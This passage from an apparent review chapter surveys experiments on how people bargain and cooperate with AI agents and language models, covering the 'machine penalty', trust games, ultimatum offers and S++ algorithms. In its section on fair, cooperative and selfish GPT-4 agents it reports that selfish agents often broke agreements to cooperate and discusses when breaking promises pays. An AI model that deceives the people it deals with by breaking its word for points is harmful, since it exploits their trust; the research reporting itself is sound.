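A language model's behaviour can change abruptly between versions. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which players take turns either to take money and end the game or to pass. In one version of the game, GPT-5.1 always passed, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third decision onward. The study suggests that OpenAI may have been correcting a tendency to flatter users. An agent that relies on a model's default behaviour could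 therefore start to bargain much harder after a routine update.

Language models also adapt poorly to some opponents. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* had people and six language models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and switched to the move it had just beaten after a win. People noticed enough of the pattern to finish about 25 points ahead of the program on average, while the language models finished about 16 points behind. The models beat a program with a different rule by more than people did.

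### Typical answers and the spread of answers

An agent can lose money by expecting everyone to respond like the average person, as the example with Fehr and Schmidt's four types showed. Expecting everyone to give the most common response is risky for the same reason, and language models tend to predict this way. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with ten "decision models", a new kind of AI model that reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The comparison used five games, including the ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The four best decision models came closer to the spread of human choices than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the remaining one showed no significant difference.

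The language models were better at giving typical answers. Saxena and colleagues measured this by how often a model's answer was more common among people than a randomly drawn person's answer. This measure can be misleading, because a model gets the best possible score by always giving the most common human answer, and several language models scored higher than people themselves. Even among the decision models, only the best four came significantly closer to the spread of human answers than a model that treated all answers as equally likely. The researchers did not test social-preference models, and the human data were public before the AI models were trained.

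### A bargaining comparison of people, language models and Bayesian agents

The agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* bargained over several turns. Qian, Zhu and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in all. If both other players accepted a trade, one of them was chosen at random to make it. People kept their gains as a bonus.

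The researchers repeated the same games with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024) and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every combination of values the others might have, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It assumes others accept any trade that earns them money. After each response, it rules out the values that are inconsistent with that response under this assumption.

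| Group | Share of the maximum possible gain | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they offered; often refused |
| People | 54–69% | Close to one chip for one chip |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Often offered more chips than they asked for; usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Similar to GPT-4o |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours, with one range for people and GPT-4o combined. With three colours, the language models reached 62% and people 59%, though their methods differed.

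Each population played only among itself, and the gains are group totals, so they don't show that a Bayesian agent would earn the most from people. The Bayesian agents' model of their counterparts was correct because those counterparts were also Bayesian agents. Overcooked agents also scored well with copies of themselves.

The Bayesian agent could draw the wrong conclusion when a person refuses a trade. Suppose it offers two green chips, worth $1.00 in total to the other player, for four blue chips that the player values at $0.20 each. Accepting would earn the player $0.20, but they refuse because two for four seems unfair. The agent assumes that players refuse only trades that wouldn't earn them money, so it concludes that a blue chip is worth at least $0.25 to this player and permanently rules out the true value. An agent that allowed for some refusals over unfairness would lower the probability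 of $0.20 without ruling it out.

### Interpretable motives and accurate fits

Models that name people's motives are easier to apply to new rules. Suppose an agent learned acceptance rates from ultimatum games in which a refusal left both players with nothing, but now it has a fallback of 30 points if the responder refuses, and the responder knows this. Fehr and Schmidt's formula still predicts the 30% drop in acceptance thresholds calculated earlier. The prediction may be wrong, but a designer can see where it comes from and test it. A network trained only on the old games has no information about fallbacks, yet it may still predict an acceptance rate with high confidence.

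*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares machine learning algorithms with economic models at predicting how much money people consider a lottery to be worth. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, but the economic models did better when the domains differed. The result may not hold for bargaining, since lotteries involve no other player, but it is a reason not to choose a model of a counterpart only by its accuracy on familiar games.

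A written instruction to a language model can fail to transfer in the same way. Manning and Horton give the example of a $20 dictator game in which people offer $6 to $9. Telling a model to pick a number in that range reproduces the data perfectly but makes no sense in a $5 game. Telling it to be self-interested but fair may fit the $20 game equally well and still give a usable prediction for the $5 game. Testing on held-out data from the $20 game would not reveal the difference, so a designer has to test the model on a different game.

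However, a named motive is only as useful as the theory behind it. Zhu and colleagues used a network to find that noise depends on the game, which standard models had left out. Researchers can also search for readable models directly. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used an automated tool to find such models from the choices of people and language models, without starting from an existing theory. These models are easier to inspect than a network, but they may describe behaviour without explaining it.

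An agent can also start with a fixed set of possible motives and learn how strong each one is in a given person. Stanley and colleagues found that people do something similar when they predict one another's choices in dictator games. In the model that best explained these predictions, people hold a probability distribution over the other person's motives and update it after each choice. This model explained the predictions better than more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into fixed types.

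An example with Fehr and Schmidt's four types shows how an agent could use this. Suppose a responder refuses 30 points out of 100. This rules out the types with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, who would have accepted. In the population, 30% of people have $\alpha = 1$ and 10% have $\alpha = 4$, so this responder has a 75% chance of being the first type and a 25% chance of being the second. Offering 34 would satisfy only the first type and earn the agent 49.5 points on average, while offering 45 would satisfy both and earn it 55. The agent should raise its next offer to 45, unless it suspects that the person refused 30 to get a better offer.

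## Whether people show social preferences toward machines

Most of the fairness parameters discussed so far come from people who were facing other people or believed they were. These parameters may not fully apply to an agent that discloses it is a machine, because people cooperate less when they know their partner is one. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's reactions to a human partner and to a machine that performed equally well, and pooled the results of 146 of them. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people showed less of the behaviour toward machines.

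| Response | Difference | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving in dictator games | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust, measured by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

If behaviour follows a normal distribution, the first row means the average person facing a human is more prosocial than about 74% of people facing a machine. The last row is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues' category of strategic choices includes those motivated by fairness or reciprocity as well as those that maximise money. An average near zero could therefore hide changes in both.

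The review also bears on the earlier argument that people may see no intentions behind a machine's offer. On average, people attributed less capacity for intentional action (−0.71) and less responsibility for outcomes (−0.51) to machines than to humans. But the difference in perceived capacity for intentional action was large only face to face. When people interacted through a computer, it was −0.37, which is not distinguishable from zero. The difference in responsibility came mostly from studies in which people imagined an interaction. An agent that negotiates on a screen therefore shouldn't assume that people will excuse its offers as unintended.

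When Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, they found no study of generative AI that met their criteria, so their averages are based on reactions to older chatbots, robots and scripted programs.

### Repaying trust

The trust experiment by Karpus and colleagues separates what people expect of a machine from how they treat it. Its AI players copied choices that humans had made in the same game. About 75% of second movers shared with a human who had trusted them, but only 26 of 77 (34%) shared with an AI that had done the same.

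Different expectations can't explain this gap. Before they learned the first mover's choice, 79% of second movers expected a human to trust them and 83% expected it of an AI. First movers also trusted the AI about as often as a human (78% and 74%).

An agent that learned only from games between people would wrongly choose to trust. At a sharing rate of 34%, trusting earns 24 points on average, compared with 30 for stopping.

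In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. People again had similar expectations of both partners, and among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. The result was similar in the game of chicken, where two defectors both get nothing (69% with a human and 56% with an AI).

Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test whether people just like to beat machines. In this game, two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector always gets 50 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who defects on a cooperator therefore finishes 50 points ahead but earns 50 fewer than by cooperating. 86% of people cooperated with a human and 80% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to take advantage of machines when they earn more by doing so, and much less when the only reward is to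 finish ahead.

In the trust game, trusting is also the selfish choice for a first mover who expects to get 70 points, so the AI's trust was arguably not a favour. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner takes a risk with no chance of earning more. The participant then chooses between $1 for each player and $2 for themselves with nothing for the partner. 21 of 49 people shared with a human partner, but only 11 of 51 shared with an AI. Those who took everything reported feeling significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

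In terms of guilt aversion, this looks like a lower sensitivity $\theta$ toward machines. But people may instead believe that a program can't be disappointed, in which case they would feel no guilt at any $\theta$. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measured what people expected the AI to do, not what they thought the AI expected of them.

The gap also depends on the country. In their 2025 comparison of Japan and the United States, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that Americans exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated the two about equally.

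### Who receives the machine's money

A participant who keeps a machine's points hurts nobody if nobody would have received them. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Only nine paid the machine's earnings to a real person.

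They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one of which was better for the chooser. Some chose as dictators, and others as second movers whose partner had just given up a fixed outcome to let them choose. The partner was a human or a machine, and what people were told about the machine's earnings varied.

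The second column of the table shows how often people made the less selfish choice. The third shows the average $\beta$, which here is the weight people put on the partner's payoff when they are ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The last two columns extrapolate to the trust game by assuming that the 75% sharing rate with a human would fall in the same proportion as the rates in the second column.

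| Partner | Less selfish choice | $\beta$ | Implied sharing in the trust game | First mover's average from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.9% | 0.35 | 75% | 53 |
| Machine, another participant gets the money | 24.3% | 0.24 | 61% | 43 |
| Machine, its programmer gets the money | 23.5% | 0.25 | 59% | 41 |
| Machine, no information | 14.5% | about 0 | 36% | 25 |
| Machine "earns" the money itself | 13.4% | about 0 | 34% | 24 |
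| Machine, nobody gets the money | 9.4% | about 0 | 24% | 16 |

Stopping earns 30 points, so on these figures an agent should trust people who know that somebody will receive its money, and should stop with anyone else. The 34% in the fifth row equals the rate Karpus and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that their participants thought of the AI's points as going to no one in particular.

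Reciprocity followed the same pattern. When a human made a kind first move, people put 0.13 more weight on that person's payoff. Von Schenk and colleagues found no difference in reciprocity toward a machine when a human received its money, but they found no reciprocity when nobody received the money or when people had no information about this. A trusted second mover shares if the total weight they put on the first mover's payoff is at least 0.3. If trusting counts as a kind move, the average weight is about 0.48 toward a human, 0.37 toward a machine with a human beneficiary and at most 0.06 toward a machine without one.

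People's $\beta$ toward a machine can be near zero even if their preferences haven't changed. If nobody receives the machine's points, its payoff $\pi_j$ is really zero whatever the screen shows, so even someone who cares a great deal about other people's money has no reason to give up any of their own. The same explanation applies to the participants von Schenk and colleagues call "spiteful", who made up 11% of people with human partners but 55% when nobody got the machine's money. Most of that 55% can't have been spiteful in the usual sense, because no other person's money was at stake.

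People also seem to adopt beliefs that make selfishness easier. Among decision-makers who had no information about the machine's earnings, 42% wrote afterwards that nobody received the money. Only 18% of 150 people who read the same instructions with no money at stake thought so. An agent that doesn't say whom it works for should probably expect people to treat it as if it worked for nobody.

It is less clear how people treat a machine that earns money for an organisation, which is the usual case in business. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and told people that the AI earned money for an institution, people still exploited it. But in von Schenk and colleagues' study, people were nearly as generous to a programmer, whose share went into a research budget, as to another participant. Perhaps people pictured a person behind "the programmer" but not behind "the institution",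 though neither study tested this.

The penalty is also small when a machine decides for a particular person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided in place of another participant, who still received the payoff. In the trust game, people returned only 8% less on average when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust (2.35 instead of 2.55). Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, about half the drop that Karpus and colleagues found.

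Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how people weigh a partner's payoff when they earn less than the partner, and concluded that people dislike earning less than a machine as much as earning less than a human. But the estimated dislike toward humans was small. Converted to Fehr and Schmidt's $\alpha$, it is 0.07, compared with an average of 0.47 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, so it had little room to be weaker toward machines. We therefore have to look to bargaining experiments to learn whether people will refuse a machine's low offers.

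### Offers to machines and refusals of their offers

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used the three-round game that Ann and Ben played earlier, in which the equilibrium opening offer is 16 points out of 100. In Osaka, 78 students each played the game ten times, changing roles and partners as they went, and were paid for one of those games.

The researchers divided the students into three groups of 26. One group played among themselves. The second played GPT-5.4 and knew its points would not affect anybody's pay. The third also played GPT-5.4, but its points could affect pay because each student had an even chance of receiving their own earnings or what GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against another student.

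| | Human partner | GPT-5.4, no beneficiary | GPT-5.4, possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among their 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people received | 102 | 129 | 126 |
| Share of these that they accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average earnings of human first movers | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |

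People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered one another, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and the round. The offers were still far above the equilibrium. Of the 390 opening offers people made, one was 16 and one was lower.

Fu and colleagues attribute the lower offers to weaker social preferences toward AI. But if people offered less because no one would receive the points, they should have offered more when someone might, and the average offer hardly changed. Fu and colleagues suggest that the beneficiary made little difference because first movers had such a strong position. A simpler explanation is that people offered what they thought GPT-5.4 would accept. People who played GPT-5.4 were somewhat more likely to report probing for the lowest acceptable offer, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

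On average, people were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from GPT-5.4 as from a human. This comparison covers only mild unfairness, because GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. Forty is the most a second mover could gain by refusing, since all 100 points are worth only 40 to them a round later. In the group where no one benefited from GPT-5.4's points, all 18 people who refused made counteroffers that would have earned them less than accepting. This suggests that some people will give up points to refuse a machine's offer even when the machine's own points are worthless.

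Some of these refusals may have been mistakes. In the later rounds, people accepted nearly all of GPT-5.4's offers but still refused some offers from humans. For rounds 6 to 10, the researchers estimate that people were significantly less willing to accept an unfair offer from a human than from GPT-5.4 without a beneficiary. They suggest that people come to see a low offer as deliberate when it comes from a human, but not when it comes from a machine. An agent with regular customers may therefore get fewer refusals over time, at least for offers around 40.

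When GPT-5.4's earnings could go to a student, people refused only 3 of its 126 unfair offers. This is the experiment's clearest effect of having a human beneficiary. Although it comes from two groups of 26 people who each made several decisions, it remains significant at the 5% level in an analysis that allows for those repeated decisions. However, participants had to work out from the rule for their own pay that the AI's points could end up in another person's pay, and many said afterwards that the rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

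Dvorak and colleagues found a similar drop in offers. Their proposers offered 4.53 points out of 10 when ChatGPT would respond for the other person, compared with 4.81 when that person would respond. The lowest offer that responders would accept hardly changed, from 4.12 points when a person made the offer to 4.17 when ChatGPT did. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and co-authors in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from a human.

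Fu and colleagues describe another ultimatum experiment, in which Ozkes and co-authors found little overall difference in how people played against human and algorithmic opponents. But people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

The two experiments with a human beneficiary had opposite results on refusals. In the Osaka experiment, people accepted unfair offers more often from GPT-5.4 than from humans when a student might benefit. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people became slightly more demanding when ChatGPT acted for another participant. One possible reason is that the student was a bystander, whom a refusal would have hurt through no fault of their own, while in many of Dvorak and colleagues' games the beneficiary had chosen to let ChatGPT decide. A customer who refuses an offer from a company's agent is probably closer to the second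 case, since the company chose to use the agent.

### What people consider acceptable from a machine

Experiments on social norms can help explain why refusals change so little. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had people rate every possible division of £10 from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). Participants earned a bonus if they gave the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of rather than their own opinions.

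A representative British sample of 1,153 people rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, both for a human dictator and for a language model acting on a human's behalf. But they rated the model's divisions about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than identical human ones whenever the recipient got between £0 and £7, including when the split was equal.

In a second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to refuse an ultimatum offer. For offers of half or less, participants' answers did not differ significantly between human and language-model offers, so the experiment gave no evidence that people think a machine's low offers deserve either more or less tolerance than a human's. For offers above half, they considered it more appropriate to refuse the model, by about 0.12 to 0.17.

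The result for generous offers is puzzling. People might feel less obliged to be gracious toward a machine, which would explain the result and fit the weak positive reciprocity that von Schenk and colleagues found. Yet in the experiment by Borthakur and co-authors, people refused advantageous offers from an AI less often than from a human. People's statements about what is appropriate may not predict how they respond when they would lose money by refusing.

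Niszczota and Antoniou also found that people considered it no less appropriate for a language model to refuse a human's low offer than for a human to do so. An agent that turns down a bad deal on its owner's behalf is therefore unlikely to offend people merely because it is a machine.

### Expecting a machine to be rational

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a machine to reason differently. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with the earlier game of guessing two-thirds of the average. In April 2024, 72 students each played it for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against both ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

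The average number fell from 29 against students to 23 against the language models. The drop came mostly from more people choosing zero, the equilibrium number, and especially from the 12 students whose other answers showed a good grasp of the game. Those who chose zero often explained that language models reason well. Some also expected the models to cooperate, which surprised the researchers. (If everyone chooses zero, they share the prize.)

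In fact, both models chose 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt their results, because any lower number wins against two players who choose 50. All the students had played several versions of the game against people before they faced the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had thought about the game for longer. People's expectations may also have changed since 2024, now that far more people use language models.

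People could be offering machines less because they believe machines are rational. A proposer who thinks an AI will accept any positive amount has a selfish reason to offer little, even if they care about fairness as much as before. The equilibrium model may then predict how people play against machines better than how they play against each other. The change is small in bargaining, though, since the students in Osaka still offered GPT-5.4 more than twice the equilibrium amount.

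The evidence conflicts on whether people expect machines to cooperate. In one-shot games, Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference between what people expected of an AI and of a human, and people trusted the AI as often as a human. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and trusted it 62% of the time, compared with 74% for humans. In the stag hunt, they cooperated with ChatGPT 70% of the time, compared with 76% for humans. Karpus and colleagues saw an equally large gap in their stag hunt, but their 205 participants were too few to establish it, so the real disagreement between the studies is about trust.

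Study design may explain some of the difference between the two results. Dvorak and colleagues asked the same people to decide for both a human and an AI partner, which draws attention to the contrast, whereas Karpus and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of partner. Karpus and colleagues first described their AI as being developed to reason like humans, which might have raised expectations, but people expected just as much cooperation when repeat experiments described it differently.

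### Which parameters to change

A designer with data only from games between people could start with the following adjustments.

| Parameter | People know that a person receives the agent's money | People think nobody does, or have no information |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, concern for the other when ahead | Multiply by about 0.7 | Set near 0 |
| Positive reciprocity | Keep | Set near 0 |
| $\alpha$, as estimated from refusals | Keep | Keep for newcomers, perhaps lower it with experience |
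| $\theta$, sensitivity to guilt | Lower it, by an unknown amount | Set near 0 |

The factor of 0.7 is von Schenk and colleagues' estimate toward a machine with a beneficiary (0.24 or 0.25) divided by their estimate toward a human (0.35). The entries for $\theta$ are the least certain because none of these experiments estimated $\theta$ directly. They rest on reported feelings and on choices that a lower $\beta$ could also explain.

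Facing a machine thus seems to reduce people's generosity more than their resistance to unfair offers. An agent that moves first in a trust game needs to account for this drop in generosity, but a proposer in an ultimatum game can mostly rely on acceptance rates from games between people. In the earlier example of a selfish agent choosing between offers of 36 and 20 points, the evidence on refusals favours 36.

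The agent needs a separate correction when it predicts what people will offer *it*. People offered machines about 8% less in Osaka and 6% less in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, whether or not a person received the money. If they offer less because they expect machines to accept less, a designer could lower the acceptance threshold that the agent assumes people attribute to it, as Ficici and Pfeffer's model allows. Lowering $\beta$ would be the wrong correction in that case.

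None of these changes should apply when people are unsure whether they are facing a person or a machine. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' games, participants knew that the other person could let ChatGPT decide but not whether they had. People delegated 41% of these decisions. Participants expected delegation to be common but still treated the unknown partner much as they treated a human.

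## How an agent's own fairness changes what people do

The parameter adjustments in the previous section assume that people have formed their view of the agent before it acts. In practice they also react to what it does and says, so the agent's objective affects the behaviour that its model of them has to predict. A company that replaces a generous agent with a greedy one can't safely keep using the acceptance rates it collected with the generous one.

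### Algorithms that learn and talk

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. The best one, S++, soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself. Pairs of S++ and a person cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people didn't cooperate consistently with one another either.

S++ chooses among a set of ready-made strategies, some of which bully the partner while others seek a fair deal. It keeps an aspiration level $\alpha$ (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's $\alpha$), which is the average payoff it expects to be able to get, and considers only strategies that could earn at least that much. After following a strategy for $m$ rounds and earning $R$ per round, it changes its aspiration to

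$$\lambda^m\alpha + (1-\lambda^m)R,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and suppose that $\lambda^m = 0.8$ and S++ starts with an aspiration of 70, the payoff from mutual cooperation. If its partner keeps defecting and S++ earns 30 a round, its aspiration falls to 62, 56, 50.5 and then 46. At that point it will also consider taking turns to exploit each other, which averages 50.

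Crandall and colleagues then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new version, S#, announces what it plans to do under its current strategy and considers the partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. In the final experiment, 66 people played three repeated games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and less praise than people did, but people rated its messages as equally useful.

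Pairs of S# players cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to S# usually doing what it had said it would do and rarely defecting once both sides had begun to cooperate. Many people did defect at that point, and almost all of them earned less as a result.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied what 698 people believed about their partner in a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. The partner was either a person or the algorithm S++, which sent no messages, and about half the participants were given false information about which it was. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed the partner was a bot, which eliminated S++'s advantage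 when they were correctly told they were playing with one.

Whether people believed their partner was a bot or a human made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third, they cooperated significantly less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, even when both had made the same moves. Good behaviour over 50 rounds didn't remove the gap, and neither did telling another 190 people that they would do better by treating the bot as if it were human.

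In response to this treatment, the bot lowered its aspiration level further when people knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. When an agent learns from experience, people's distrust can become self-fulfilling, because the agent gradually stops trying to cooperate with partners who expected little of it.

### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, published in *National Science Review*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could do better with a different objective when people know it is a machine. Their experiment involved 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Half knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

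Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two free-form messages.

Each agent was a copy of GPT-4 with one of three instructions. The cooperative agent was told to care about both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent only about its own. The fair agent was told to value fairness and the other player's payoff but to put its own interests somewhat first. The instructions did not specify which move to make or whether to keep promises.

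*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the rates below for the 576 students who knew what they were facing. The last column is calculated from those rates, on the assumption that the two sides chose independently after an agreement.

| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Students then defected | Partner then defected | Partner's average points after an agreement |
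|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 51 |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 38 |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 29 |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 41 |

Over all rounds, students cooperated with fair agents 3.8 percentage points less than with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 16.9 points for cooperative agents and 26.5 for selfish ones.

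The fair agents did so by reaching more agreements. Students still broke their word to a fair agent more often than to a human, so the machine penalty persisted in how they treated their promises, but the additional agreements mostly made up for it. Multiplying the rate of agreement by the rate at which students kept their agreements gives the share of rounds in which they agreed to cooperate and then did so, which was about 41% with humans and 38% with fair agents.

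These figures also weaken the earlier conclusion, drawn from trust games between people, that a promise in someone's own words is good evidence that they will cooperate. Here, most students who had agreed with a machine to cooperate went on to defect.

Afterwards the students rated their partners from −3 to 3. The average ratings were:

| Partner | Trustworthy | Fair | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
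| Human | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fair agent | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Selfish agent | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Students trusted the cooperative agents most and rated their messages the clearest and most courteous, yet they exploited these agents more than they exploited the fair ones. They seem to have thought the cooperative agents were nice but a little stupid. Among students who played machines, those who thought their partners were intelligent cooperated more, but how trustworthy they thought their partners were made no clear difference after adjusting for other ratings.

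The strongest predictor of a student's cooperation was their estimate of how much other students cooperated, and these estimates were highest in the group that played fair agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established a norm of cooperation. But students made the estimates after playing, so the false consensus effect described earlier could also explain why they were high.

### How strong the evidence for fair agents is

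Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents succeeded because they behaved like people, who are willing to cooperate but stop if others don't. When they pooled the three kinds of agent, they found that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This pattern may largely reflect other differences between the three kinds of agent. At the rates above, a student who played ten fair agents saw fewer than one broken agreement on average, which seems too few to change anyone's behaviour much. It would therefore be rash to conclude that designers should make agents break a few promises.

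The groups also differed in city and gender balance. According to the list of sessions in the 2024 version, all the students who knowingly played fair agents were in Xi'an, while the other three groups who knew what kind of partner they had were in Kunming. About 68% of the Xi'an group were women, compared with 48% of the group that played humans. The Xi'an students may have been more cooperative regardless of the agents.

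Among students who didn't know what their partners were, those who played fair agents cooperated only 4 points more than those who played cooperative agents, not a significant difference. The two groups were also in different cities. The evidence that selfish agents discourage cooperation is stronger, since people cooperated least with them in both halves of the experiment.

The lack of a significant difference between fair agents and humans does not prove that the penalty was gone. The confidence interval runs from 5 points in favour of the fair agents to 13 points against them, so it includes a penalty as large as the one Karpus and colleagues found in their prisoner's dilemma.

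### Whether the agent should be fair itself

An agent could predict people's fairness perfectly and still maximize only its own points. The simplest argument for giving it its own concern for fairness is that people cooperate more with it. An agreement with a fair agent led to about 109 points for the pair, compared with 87 when the agent was selfish, by the same calculation as in the table. A designer who cares about the pair's total, or about the customer, should prefer the fair agent.

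How an agent treats people may also affect third parties. *AI-induced indifference* (2022) reports that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less likely to act prosocially afterwards, even in a different context. A company that counts only its own profits would ignore this harm to others.

If the agent's objective is its own points, though, the argument fails in this experiment. After an agreement, selfish agents averaged 41 points and fair agents 38. Agents had a new partner every round, so a selfish agent could break its word without losing future agreements with that person. Breaking its word would be riskier for an agent that deals with the same people again.

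The main objection to a kind agent is that people will take advantage of it, as they did in the experiments on algorithm exploitation. Students promised to cooperate with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents and then defected 68% of the time. They lost nothing by defecting, because those agents never defected after an agreement.

Conditional fairness is the natural reply: the agent cooperates with people who cooperate and withdraws from those who don't. How well this works depends on what the agent can observe before it has to act. In the game above, both sides choose at once, so the agent has to rely on a prediction. Let $p$ be the chance that the person cooperates. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's utility does at least as well by cooperating if

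$$p\,(70\beta - 10) \ge (1-p)\,(30 + 70\alpha).$$

If the person cooperates, the agent gives up 10 points by cooperating too but avoids being 70 ahead. If the person defects, the agent loses 30 points by cooperating and ends up 70 behind. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the agent should cooperate only if the probability $p$ that the person cooperates is at least 67%.

Students kept only 43% of their agreements with fair agents, so an agent with these preferences and an accurate model of its counterpart would have defected. Even an agent that didn't mind being behind ($\alpha = 0$) would have needed a $\beta$ of about 0.71 to cooperate. The fair agents kept 90% of their agreements, so they were either much more generous than these preferences imply or much too optimistic about people. A better counterpart model could have made them less cooperative, and students might then have cooperated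 less too.

Conditional fairness works better when the agent can move second. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 70, 30, 100 and 0, the agent announces that it will copy the other player's move. A person who believes this expects 70 from cooperating and 30 from defecting, so even a selfish person cooperates. The agent doesn't need to know the person's preferences, and nobody can exploit it.

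In repeated games, the agent can respond to what the person did in earlier rounds. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long runs of defection. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say this is why it sustained cooperation better than people did. Crandall and colleagues found that rules like copying the partner's last move did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full range of games, partly because these rules didn't adapt to the partner.

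Conditional treatment may also reduce the machine penalty. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Rewards and punishments each increased people's cooperation with partners they assumed were machines, but only the two together eliminated the penalty. This fits the idea that an agent should reward kindness as well as punish exploitation.

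Conditional fairness can't protect an agent that must move first with a stranger it will never meet again, as in a single trust game. The agent has to either accept losing some points to people who don't reciprocate or decline to trust the stranger.

### Warmth in negotiation

Agents can also differ in manner, apart from how they want to divide the money. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with one another about 120,000 times over a purchase, a lease and a job. Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance.

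Warm agents reached more deals than colder agents but earned fewer points per deal, while dominant agents earned more per deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still earned more points overall, mainly because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

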